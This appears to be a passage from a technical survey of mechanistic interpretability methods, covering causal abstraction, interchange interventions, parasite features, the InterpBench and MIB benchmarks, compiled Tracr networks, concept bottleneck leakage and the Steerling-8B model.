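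Interventions carry over too, but they become more complicated. Setting $B_2$ to 1 in $M$ changes the output for this input from 0 to 1. To get the same effect in $M^*$, $D_2$ has to equal $D_1$, so we replace the rule for $D_2$ with "copy $D_1$". This adds a connection that the circuit doesn't have. To set $B_1$ to 0, we set $D_1$ to 0 and change the rule for $D_2$ to "1 if $A_3$ and $A_4$ differ". (The paper describes this intervention as setting $B_1$ to 0 but gives the rules for $B_1 = 1$.) Setting $D_1$ to 0 without changing the rule for $D_2$ would have no effect on the output.

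Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that $M^*$ implements the algorithm $M$, as far as causal explanation goes. The re-description specifies which operations on $M^*$ have the same effects as setting $B_1$ or $B_2$, and many philosophers think a good causal explanation provides this kind of control. They even see the theorem as a positive result, because its proof shows how to control a network that solves a task in terms of any algorithm for that task.

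The recipe has limited use. In the "and" example, we had to look up the target model's answer before we could assign a state to the pair (4, 2). The map produces the right effects because we put the answers into it, so controlling the network through the map gives us no information that we didn't already have from the target model.

Geiger and colleagues also take seriously the intuition that $M^*$ works differently from $M$, and they try to explain it by the predictions each circuit supports. Suppose a child can solve the puzzle when the first pair shows shapes and the second shows faces. If she follows $M$, she has a step that judges whether the second pair matches. Once she can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she can feed arrows into that step, and we should expect her to solve the puzzle with arrows straight away. If she follows $M^*$, she has no such step, and we have no reason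 to expect this. The two circuits make identical predictions for the original 16 inputs and differ only when the task is extended to new ones.

On this view, a good explanation should use variables that are native to the system, meaning that they fit how the system handles new inputs. Geiger and colleagues suggest this as a reason to prefer linear maps for neural networks. Their best evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who found that variables located with linear maps help to predict when a language model will fail on unfamiliar inputs. But Geiger and colleagues don't define "native" precisely, and they expect the right restriction to differ between brains and artificial networks. So the proposal does not resolve the dilemma in advance, and researchers still have to choose a family of maps and then check whether its explanations predict anything new.

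### Linear maps can mislead too

Linear maps can also make a variable appear where there is none, so researchers can't avoid the problem by using only linear maps and accepting that they will miss some things. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a case where a simple rotation misleads. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises and extends it.

Makelov's illusion needs only two coordinates. In one example, the first, $c$, is −1 or 1 depending on some feature of the input, but no later layer uses it. The second, $d$, is 0 for every natural input, though the network would output yes if $d$ were positive. The network therefore doesn't use the feature. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives $c + d$ and $c - d$ (apart from a constant factor). If the base is $(-1, 0)$ and the source is $(1, 0)$, swapping in only $c + d$ from the source gives $c + d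 = 1$ and $c - d = -1$, so $c = 0$ and $d = 1$. The network then outputs yes, and the feature appears to control the output.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in the same year that a swap isn't wrong merely because it involves a coordinate that later layers ignore. If the feature naturally moved both coordinates, between $(-1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$, then $c + d$ would be the right coordinate to swap, even though later layers still ignore $c$. Real variables may well overlap in this way with directions that have no effect. The reply is convincing on this point, but it means that a researcher can't distinguish the illusion from the genuine case by geometry alone, and also has to know how the coordinates vary on natural inputs.

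The 2026 paper describes a broader class of misleading results, called parasite features. Each combines a direction that separates inputs by one property with a direction that steers the output in some other respect. Unlike in Makelov's case, the network may normally use both directions, but for unrelated purposes.

The opening example is a language model that uses the subject's grammatical number to choose between "is" and "are". Adding a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, and whose output connects to nothing, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. But a map that combines this neuron with the direction for number can yield a "variable" by which the subject's *gender* determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

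Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always make such a connection if the two directions are distinct enough and the states are well enough separated. The map measures how far source and base differ along the separating direction, multiplies the difference by a factor $\lambda$, and moves the base by that amount along the steering direction. Suitable values of $\lambda$ satisfy

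$$\frac{m + \delta_{\text{steer}}}{2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}} \le \lambda < \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{spread}}.$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\delta_{\text{disc}}$ is a distance from zero that every natural state exceeds along the separating direction, on one side for each class. Two states of different classes therefore differ by more than $2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}$.
- $\delta_{\text{steer}}$ is the distance from zero along the steering direction beyond which the output is settled one way or the other.
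- $m$ is the largest distance from zero of any natural state along the steering direction.
- The gap is the smallest distance between a natural state and the steering threshold.
- The spread is the largest difference within one class along the separating direction.

A swap between classes always pushes the state far enough to change the output if $\lambda$ is at least as large as the left side, and a swap within a class never does if $\lambda$ is below the right side. The theorem requires the right side to exceed the left, so that some $\lambda$ meets both conditions. It does not require the model to connect the two directions. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

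The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. After rotating the coordinates, a map could also stretch and skew two of them. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, this was enough to make the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. The result is harmless here because nobody would propose it as an account of English grammar.

The other main case is more worrying because the variable is plausible. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and an obvious hypothesis is that it has a variable for carrying the one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so copying the second sum's carry variable into the first should change the answer to 81. Earlier attempts to find this variable with rotations had failed, but the swap worked in coordinates found with the slightly richer maps.

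To check what these coordinates did, Sutter and colleagues then moved the model's state to points throughout the two-dimensional space the map had found and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but moving the state along the other diagonal changed the answer by 10. With genuine subject–verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

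They also removed both dimensions from the model's activations. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The model evidently doesn't need these two dimensions much to add numbers. This isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. It also doesn't show that Llama has no carry variable, since the model might store one non-linearly.

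A parasite can also pass the checks for unnatural activations. The steering direction may be active on many ordinary inputs, so a swap can produce a state that the model often reaches, just not from this base. One weakness of the concept is that a feature counts as a parasite only if its two directions are "causally independent" in the model, and the paper gives sufficient conditions for this but no full definition. Independence is obvious for gender and verb number, but the extra experiments were needed to argue for it between a carry and a change of 10 in the answer.

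### A fixed alignment and a learned one

Interchange intervention training (IIT) uses the same test as these searches, but its successes need not be equally empty, because it usually changes the network's weights to fit an alignment chosen in advance. The theorem instead relies on choosing a map to fit a finished network.

The theorem does not guarantee that a network will pass under a fixed alignment, and most networks fail. In the experiments of Sutter and colleagues on hierarchical equality, aligning variables with plain neurons generally gave the lowest IIA of all the methods, even though they searched for the best neurons. The test is not trivial, because an accurate network can fail it, as the BERT trained with data augmentation did. When IIT raises the score under the same alignment, the improvement must come from the network, because nothing else changed.

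The theorem is compatible with the claim that a network trained with IIT realises its target model under the stated alignment, but it rules out the stronger claim that the target model is therefore *the* algorithm the network uses. If the network meets the five assumptions, each rival algorithm also fits it under some non-linear map.

A fixed alignment also doesn't guarantee that training produces the mechanism the engineer intended. A network could keep a second copy of a variable outside the aligned neurons and read the aligned neurons only when the two copies disagree. Swapping in a different value would make them disagree, so the network would use the aligned neurons and pass every swap. On natural inputs the copies always agree, so it would rely on the second copy instead. There is no particular reason to expect ordinary training to produce this, but a high IIA can't rule it out. A researcher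 would have to search the rest of the layer for the second copy.

A high score is much weaker evidence if training adjusts the alignment map along with the weights. If the map is unrestricted and the network already solves the task, then by the theorem some map passes every swap without any change to the weights. A high score therefore doesn't show that training gave the network any new structure. Several protections remain, but none is complete.

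The simplest fix is to stop the map from adapting to the network. An engineer could learn a map first, freeze it, and only then train the network's weights. The map's coordinates don't have to be neurons, because a random rotation chosen before training and never changed can't adapt to the network either.

If the map has to keep changing, restricting it to rotations or something equally simple helps. This excludes lookup tables like the one for the "and" network, though parasite features show that it doesn't exclude every false result. The engineer should also fit the same kind of map, with the same amount of data, to an untrained copy of the network and to a copy trained without IIT. Only the difference in IIA can count as an effect of the training. With the non-linear maps that Sutter and colleagues used on Pythia, an untrained copy already scores almost 100%, so training can barely raise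 the score.

The remaining checks apply to the trained network. With its weights and the map frozen, the alignment should still work on new kinds of input, such as sentences with unfamiliar names. If the aligned coordinates encode a variable that the task requires, removing them should also damage the network's ordinary answers far more than removing random coordinates does. The supposed carry variable in Llama failed this last check, although its swaps had worked.

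## Networks built around a known circuit to test explanations

Nobody knows whether Llama has a variable for carrying the one. If a method searches for this variable and doesn't find it, researchers can't tell whether the method missed it or it isn't there. To find out how far they can trust the method, they need to try it on networks whose mechanism they already know.

Researchers first tested circuit-search methods against circuits that people had worked out by hand. The best-known one is in GPT-2 small and completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. Rohan Gupta and colleagues, who released the benchmark *InterpBench* in 2024, checked this circuit by swapping the activations of GPT-2's components on 10,000 such sentences. Swapping a component inside the circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside it, but some outside components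 had more effect than some inside ones. These averages exclude one component in the first layer that changed the answer 99.9% of the time. That component isn't in the circuit because the people who worked out the circuit never studied it, so a search method that correctly reported it would get a lower score.

### A program compiled into weights

One way to get a network with a known mechanism is to write its weights instead of training them. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and passes it from layer to layer. Attention heads move information between tokens, feed-forward layers process each token separately, and both add their results to the list. The programs are written in RASP, a language that Gail Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021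 around these two kinds of operation. This program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every "x" with 1 and every other token with 0. The second selects, for each position, all positions up to and including it. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the input "x a c x", this gives:

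| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions averaged | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Output | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiler first draws a graph of the program's operations and works out which values each variable can take. It then translates the first line into a feed-forward layer and the other two into an attention head, which at position 3 gives each of the first three tokens a weight of 1/3. Finally, it assigns these blocks to layers, reserves separate coordinates for each variable and writes out the weight matrices. The finished network keeps 14 numbers per token. Twelve describe the input, one holds the mark and one holds the answer.

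Compiled networks look very different from trained ones, which tend to spread each variable over many neurons. Most compiled weights are zero, and each variable keeps its own coordinates through every layer, even in layers that don't use it. A search method could therefore do well on a compiled network just because each variable has its own coordinates. Lindner and colleagues advise treating such tests as a minimum bar. They also mention the opposite risk, that a method may depend on properties only trained networks have.

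They tried to make their networks more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the list of numbers, while all the other weights stayed fixed. For the program above, 6 numbers per token were enough. But a compressed network for sorting numbers no longer followed its program exactly, so the program was no longer an exact standard for checking explanations of the network. Its accuracy was nearly perfect, yet the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones averaged only about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), even though the training penalised differences in every layer's output. The original network had a separate coordinate for each position a token could move to, while the compressed one apparently encoded the position as a single quantity.

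### What plain interchange intervention training leaves out

Gupta and colleagues wanted networks with trained weights and a reliably known circuit, so they used interchange intervention training (IIT). They took compiled transformers as target models and trained new transformers to realise them. They paired each compiled attention head with a random head in the same layer of the new network. The new networks had up to four heads per layer, more than most programs need, so some heads had no counterpart in the target model.

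Plain IIT never swaps those spare parts, and they can end up affecting the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a three-node network that computes $3x + 2$. Suppose the target model computes $V = 3x$ and then adds 2, while the network has the nodes

$$A = 3x, \qquad B = x, \qquad C = -x,$$

and outputs $A + B + C + 2$. The network is always right because $B$ and $C$ cancel out. If we align $A$ with $V$, it also passes every swap. With the base 1 and the source 2, swapping $A$ gives $6 + 1 - 1 + 2 = 8$, as the target model predicts. But swapping $B$ gives $3 + 2 - 1 + 2 = 6$ instead of 5, although $B$ has no role in the target model. A search method that reported $B$ would be right about the network and wrong according to the answer key.

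Strict IIT closes this gap with an additional loss. Its three terms are

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}(\theta) = {} & w_1 \sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathrm{IntInv}(H, b, s, X),\ \mathrm{IntInv}(L^{\theta}, b, s, \Pi_X)\Big) \\
& + w_2 \sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(y_b,\ \mathrm{IntInv}(L^{\theta}, b, s, U)\Big) \\
& + w_3 \sum_{b} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(y_b,\ L^{\theta}(b)\Big).
\end{aligned}$$

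- The first term is the ordinary IIT loss, which trains the aligned part $\Pi_X$ to behave like the variable $X$.
- The second is the strictness loss. It swaps a part $U$ that stands for no variable and penalises the network if the output then differs from $y_b$, the correct answer for the base. In the example, it would penalise the answer 6.
- The third is the ordinary loss on unswapped inputs.
- The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ set the balance. Gupta and colleagues set $w_1$ and $w_3$ to 1 and chose $w_2$ between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task.

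An unaligned part may still add a fixed amount to the output, because swapping the part does not change that amount. The first version of the method also swapped only one unaligned part in each training step, so another part could learn to do the same job. For 69 later networks, the researchers swapped a random selection of unaligned parts together to discourage this duplication.

### Checking the answer key

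The full collection has 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit for names. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the program networks and the one for names in their main evaluation. They trained the networks until swapping any aligned part had the predicted effect on validation data and swapping an unaligned part never changed the output.

They then measured how often swapping each part changed the output on test data. In 11 of the 16 program networks, swapping any part of the circuit changed the output every time. Across all 17 networks, swapping a part outside the circuit changed the output at most 9% of the time, and for most of these parts it never did. But in networks trained with plain IIT, swapping outside parts often had large effects. The answer key is imperfect, though. In a network that merely copies its input, swapping one part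 of the supposed circuit had practically no effect, so a search method that left that part out would arguably be right.

A harsher test replaced all the parts outside the circuit at once with their average activations. The networks for classification tasks still gave between 63% and 100% correct answers. The network for the "x" program gave none within 0.05 of the right fraction and 84% within 0.25, a large error for a number between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing so many activations can put any network into an unusual state. The errors may also have arisen because training swapped the unaligned parts only one at a time. When the researchers set single parts to zero, some parts outside the circuit also had large effects. They concede that the circuits may not be "entirely true", but add that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. The known circuits are therefore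 most trustworthy for the kind of swap used in training.

Strict IIT produces much more realistic weights than the compiler does. For the "x" program, the divergence from an ordinary trained network's weight distribution was 0.16 with strict IIT and 6.87 with the compiler. Similar weight distributions don't show that two networks are organised alike, so the researchers also removed the parts that a search method rejected at many thresholds and compared how accuracy changed. Across five tasks, the correlation with ordinary networks was 0.80 for strict IIT networks and 0.57 for compiled ones.

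### How well search methods recover the circuits

Gupta and colleagues tested several ways of finding circuits. ACDC intervenes on each of a network's connections in turn and removes those with little effect. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. A refined version averages these gradients over several steps between the original state and the swapped one. Subnetwork probing learns a mask that switches off as many nodes or connections as possible while preserving the network's answers.

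The researchers scored each method by AUC-ROC, here the probability that it ranks a true connection above a false one. They then compared methods by the probability that a random score from one would beat a random score from the other. ACDC had a 91% probability of beating attribution patching, 74% for probing of nodes and 54% for probing of connections. It had a 55.5% probability of beating attribution patching with averaged gradients, which is too close to 50% to show which method is better with only 16 networks.

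In earlier comparisons, mostly on circuits found by hand, ACDC and probing had scored about the same. Testing on circuits that are reliably known can therefore reveal differences between methods that previously looked alike. But the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because the researchers had trained them until they passed every swap. Small gradients put methods that depend on them at a disadvantage, so part of ACDC's lead may come from how the networks were made.

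### Do the results carry over?

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which can't find the circuits in their small networks won't give faithful results on large language models either. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) allows a partial check of this claim. In it, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) scored the same methods on ordinary language models and on a network they had trained to implement a known circuit for names.

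The ordinary models have no answer key, so the benchmark measures how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. Let $m$ be the difference between the scores of two competing answers. For a circuit $C$ in a network $N$, faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the network with every part replaced by its activations on another input. If $f = 1$, the circuit prefers one answer to the other exactly as strongly as the full network. Each method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. The final score is the area between $f$ and 1 over these sizes, so lower is better. These are the results on the task with names:

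| Method | Known circuit (AUC-ROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 (distance, lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (distance, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same, gradients averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| The same, gradients averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
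| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The best method reached 0.81 on the known circuit. Even when a network has been trained to realise a circuit and its makers have recorded how the two align, a standard method may rank many of the circuit's connections below irrelevant ones. Someone without that record may therefore fail to find the explanation.

Attribution patching with averaged gradients did well on all three networks, but the results of two other methods varied. Exact patching, which measures the effect of each connection by actually intervening on it, was worse than random on the known circuit but the best method on GPT-2. Information flow routes, which compare activations without intervening, did fairly well on the known circuit but hardly better than random on Qwen. A method's performance on the known circuit therefore did not reliably predict its performance on the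 other two networks.

This is only one network with a known circuit, and Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow. The columns also measure different things. A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without containing the right connections, since many circuits in one network may give the same answers. Exact patching may have found such a circuit in GPT-2, but nobody can check this without knowing the correct connections.

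The benchmark's second track tests methods that locate variables, using interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on ordinary language models. Distributed alignment search (DAS) generally did best, partly because it is the only method that uses the target model to guide how it builds its coordinates. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that re-describe activations as a large set of mostly inactive features, did no better than plain neurons. For a city's continent in Llama, for instance, average IIA across layers was 75% with DAS, 68% with selected neurons and 64% with autoencoder features. Every method did poorly on the carry variable, with IIA reaching 65% at the best layer in Llama and staying at chance in Gemma 2. Mueller and colleagues can't tell whether the models lack such a variable or store it non-linearly, because this track has no network with a known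 variable.

Later entries have raised the scores, but this problem remains. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best circuit methods combined the rankings of several older ones or discarded connections whose effect changed sign from sample to sample. None of these entries has a score on the known circuit. On the variable track, two non-linear variants of DAS raised average IIA for a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%. Only one of them has a score for the carry variable, and it did no better than DAS (53% against 54%).

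Arad and colleagues ask for more controls because non-linear maps can find variables that a model doesn't have. Networks trained to hold a known variable in known coordinates could serve as a control. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues proposed building such networks because the ground truth for their own networks identifies only whole attention heads and layers.

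## Networks with a layer of named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is another kind of network with known variables in known places. It first predicts a list of concepts that people have named, such as whether a knee x-ray shows a bone spur, and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to turn almost any network into one. They resized one layer so that it had one neuron per concept, and added a loss that penalises each neuron when it differs from its concept's label. If $g$ is the part of the network up to this layer and $f$ the part above it, then

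$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}).$$

They tested this on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists use themselves. The other was to identify 200 species in 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. They trained the two parts in three ways:

- **Independent:** $f$ learns from the true concept labels, and $g$ learns separately to predict them.
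- **Sequential:** $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from $g$'s predictions.
- **Joint:** both learn at once, and a number $\lambda$ sets how much the concept loss counts.

| Training | Knees: error in grade (scale 0–3) | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
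| Standard, no concept loss | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

Koh and colleagues obtained the standard network's values in the last column by fitting linear classifiers to its activations after training. The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on the knees, but it lowered accuracy somewhat on the birds. It also lets a user correct the network. Replacing two predicted concepts with their true values lowered the error on knees from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

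### What realisation would require

The target model for a bottleneck network has one variable $C_j$ per concept and an output $Y = F(C_1, \dots, C_k)$. The alignment pairs each neuron with its concept and maps a score above 0.5 to "present". People choose the variables, but training usually determines the rule $F$. In the bird model, $f$ is a single linear layer, so a reader can look up how much each attribute counts towards each species. In the knee model, $f$ is a small three-layer network.

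The architecture guarantees that the answer depends only on the concept scores. Realisation also requires that any two scores with the same translation have the same effect. Scores of 0.6 and 0.9 both translate to "present", but $f$ receives the numbers themselves and can treat them differently. Researchers use the term leakage for cases where a score carries information beyond the concept's value.

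Suppose a knee counts as severe if it has both a bone spur and a narrowed joint space, and a network gives these scores:

| Knee | Spur score | Narrowing score | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spur and narrowing | 0.9 | 0.9 | severe |
| Spur only | 0.6 | 0.1 | not severe |
| Narrowing only | 0.1 | 0.9 | not severe |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | not severe |

All the concept predictions and all four answers are right. But $f$ outputs "severe" whenever the spur score exceeds 0.75, and does not use the narrowing score. A doctor looking at the second knee sees the spur clearly and changes its score from 0.6 to 1. Her correction is true and agrees with the network's own prediction, yet it changes the answer to "severe", which is wrong.

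The same failure appears in an interchange intervention with the second knee as the base and the first as the source. In the target model, the spur variable is true for both knees, so swapping it leaves the answer as "not severe". In the network, the swap replaces 0.6 with 0.9 and the answer becomes "severe". The network fails eight of the 32 possible swaps, so its IIA is 75%, the same score that a network that always answered "not severe" would get.

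When Koh and colleagues trained jointly on the knees with a very small $\lambda$, correcting the concepts to their true values slightly increased the error. They attributed this to a poorer match between the learned concepts and the true ones. On the birds, $f$ received unbounded raw scores, so no particular number meant "true", and the researchers used the 95th percentile of each concept's training scores instead. Corrections worked better when $f$ received probabilities, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They concluded that task and concept accuracy are not enough to predict how well corrections will work.

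### How leakage arises and what reduces it

Concept scores can leak information even when the network wasn't trained to encode it in them. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes networks that had to tell odd from even handwritten digits using only two concepts, "4" and "5". For any other digit, both concepts are absent, so the true concept labels don't show whether it is odd or even. The networks' concept scores still contained information that helped with the task. Scores for concepts unrelated to the task also leaked information, and leakage grew as the researchers added more random concepts.

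This happens because a score also reflects how far an input lies from the boundary between "absent" and "present". One distance reveals little about the input, but several together can locate it, much as distances from two crossing lines help to locate a point on a map. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) similarly attributes this to the scores being a projection of the data that preserves some of its structure.

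Sequential training therefore can't fully prevent leakage, even though $g$ learns the concepts before anyone has chosen a task. In the 2021 paper, leakage also persisted when researchers added unlabelled concepts to absorb the extra information, or made the concept scores uncorrelated.

A stricter remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before $f$ receives it. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) calls this a hard bottleneck. In the knee example, both spur scores become 1, so $f$ has to use the narrowing score to tell the knees apart. Each neuron now has only two states. If we take $F$ to be $f$ itself, every swap has exactly the effect that $F$ predicts, although a rounded score may still be incorrect for a given knee.

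Rounding also removes information that the task may need and the concepts don't cover. As Gao and colleagues describe, hybrid models therefore add a side channel that carries other information past the concepts. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out that this channel may also carry a concept from the bottleneck, which then can't be changed cleanly in one place. CB-LLM, a hybrid language model, uses adversarial training to remove concept information from the channel. Another design represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number, which makes the model more expressive but leaves more room for leakage. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses models that explicitly represent how concepts vary together, and methods that convert a layer of an already trained network into a bottleneck.

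### Measuring leakage

The 2024 paper on hard bottlenecks measures leakage as the information that the scores $\hat{c}$ give about the answer $y$ when the hard concepts $c$ are already known:

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c),$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. For the four knees this is zero, since the two true concepts already determine the grade. Yet the network fails a quarter of its swaps.

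More recent definitions apply to each concept separately. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as a concept's score giving more information about the answer than the concept's true label does. If the four knees are equally common, the true spur label gives 0.31 bits about the grade and the spur score gives 0.81, so half a bit leaks. The paper treats leakage between concepts as a separate form, which also occurs here because the spur score reveals the narrowing. It includes side channels as a third form of leakage, and notes that networks limited to the bottleneck can lose much of their accuracy.

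In a practical test, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) sorts the concepts from least to most relevant and trains two linear classifiers on the first few, one with true concept labels and one with predicted concepts. If the classifier trained on predicted concepts is more accurate, those predictions must contain information that the true labels don't.

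Like probes, these methods don't show whether $f$ uses what the scores contain. Testing that requires an intervention, such as replacing a knee's spur score with the score from another knee that also has a spur. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) connects what the scores contain with what $f$ uses by comparing interventions on pairs of models that have similar accuracy but leak different amounts.

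### What the labels add

A bottleneck looks readable largely because its neurons have names. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, makes the same point about causal diagrams in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. In his example, the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. Replacing these labels with random strings would leave every calculation unchanged but make the diagram look far less interpretable. Wentworth argues that interpretability consists in connecting a model's internal variables to things in the world. In his view, checking that a node labelled "tree" really represents trees is as hard as checking what a neuron represents.

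One reader agreed but thought the title was overstated, because a model's size also matters. A model with five unlabelled parameters is easier to understand than one with 5,000.

The argument also applies to causal abstraction, but concept bottlenecks have some protection because the concept loss ties each neuron to labelled examples, and researchers can measure the neuron's accuracy on new examples. But this check depends on the quality of the labels. In the bird data, Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the attributes that most of them had. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as having them. A neuron called "black wings" therefore learned whether a bird's species usually has black wings, even for photographs in which the wings are hidden.

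### When a block of coordinates keeps its meaning

Although mathematics can't supply a correct label, it can help determine whether a correct label stays correct when the coordinates change. This matters because two training runs may store the same concept in a block of several coordinates but arrange the inside of the block differently. Identifiability theory, which studies what learning can recover about the factors behind the data, often guarantees only the block as a whole. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, ask whether that is enough for causal abstraction. They assume that:

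- both causal models are deterministic;
- the coordinates fall into fixed blocks, each aligned with one concept;
- the concept model is already an exact constructive abstraction of the network's representation;
- interventions set whole blocks, not single coordinates within them;
- the alignment moves with the coordinates when they change.

Under these conditions, a reversible change $T$ preserves *every* abstraction built on the blocks if and only if

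$$T = \sigma \circ D,$$

where $D$ re-describes each block separately and $\sigma$ only reorders coordinates. Two networks that differ in this way therefore support the same concept-level predictions.

Mixing blocks can destroy the structure. Take two blocks of one binary coordinate each, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the change

$$y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_2,$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. Setting $x_1$ to 0 makes $y_1$ equal to $y_2$, so the intervention turns into "copy $y_2$ into $y_1$" and no longer sets a fixed value. The same thing happened when we re-described the circuit $M^*$, which lacked a variable for the second comparison. The first concept also now depends on both new coordinates. Zaghw and colleagues add that a change outside their class must break at least one abstraction, but may leave a particular one intact.

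They illustrated the theorem with small networks that compress and reconstruct synthetic data. They trained one reference network and ten others, and kept the four of the ten that reconstructed the data well enough. After fitting a map between matching blocks, they took changes made to a concept in the reference network and transferred them to those four. The normalised error was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction.

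The result doesn't answer Wentworth's objection, because the researchers needed labelled examples to find out which block stood for which concept. It also doesn't apply to a leaking bottleneck. If 0.6 and 0.9 translate into the same value but have different effects, the exact abstraction that the theorem assumes doesn't exist.

### Steerling-8B

Language models need far more than ten or 112 concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that the company Guide Labs trained with over 33,000 named concepts. It is a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always writing the next one. An automated system called Atlas created the concepts and labelled the training text with them.

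A concept module sits between the transformer and the final layer, which scores every possible token. It splits the transformer's state $h$ into three parts:

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}.$$

The part $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of learned vectors for the named concepts. The part $\hat{u}$ is a similar sum for about three times as many unnamed concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ contains everything else. Because the final layer is linear, each token's score is the exact sum of the three contributions, and a user can list the concepts that raised it.

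The definition of $\varepsilon$ makes the three parts add up to $h$ again, so in normal use the final layer receives the same state as it would without the module. The sum would be equally exact if the concepts were useless, so its exactness is weak evidence that they are useful. To make the model learn to rely on the concepts, Madsen and colleagues randomly drop the residual during training.

Guide Labs reports that concepts account for 87.6% of the contributions after the second stage of training. This figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction people can read. It also adds up the absolute sizes of contributions, so those that cancel out still count. If the named concepts contributed +10 to a token's score, the unnamed ones −10 and the residual +1, the concepts' share would be 95%, although the total would equal the residual's contribution.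 Removing the residual would force all contributions to come from the concepts, but Guide Labs kept it because removing it in a smaller test reduced capability too much.

Madsen and colleagues treat leakage as a problem with what a concept's variable means. If the variable for "sports" also carries information about gender, its reported numerical effect can be correct even though the label describes it incompletely. To limit leakage, they often replaced predicted concepts with the labelled ones during training, but they reduced the rate of replacement to zero in the second stage. None of their four interpretability measures tests whether a named concept's score carries information beyond its label. In a human study, raters preferred Atlas's names to human-written ones, but they judged how well the names fitted characteristic words from the labelled text, not what the model's variables encode.

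Putting concepts on the computing path also didn't ensure that people could use them to control the model. Late in the first stage of training, the researchers added concept vectors to the model's internal states to steer its text towards a topic. About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. Steering expressed the requested concept more strongly than a written prompt did (1.07 against 0.91 out of 2), but the quality of the text was much lower (0.97 against 1.59). Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model never having encountered such interventions in training. They then trained the model to respond to these interventions, which raised the scores to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. This step resembles interchange intervention training, but its aim is to produce words that express a topic rather than to match a target model's answer.

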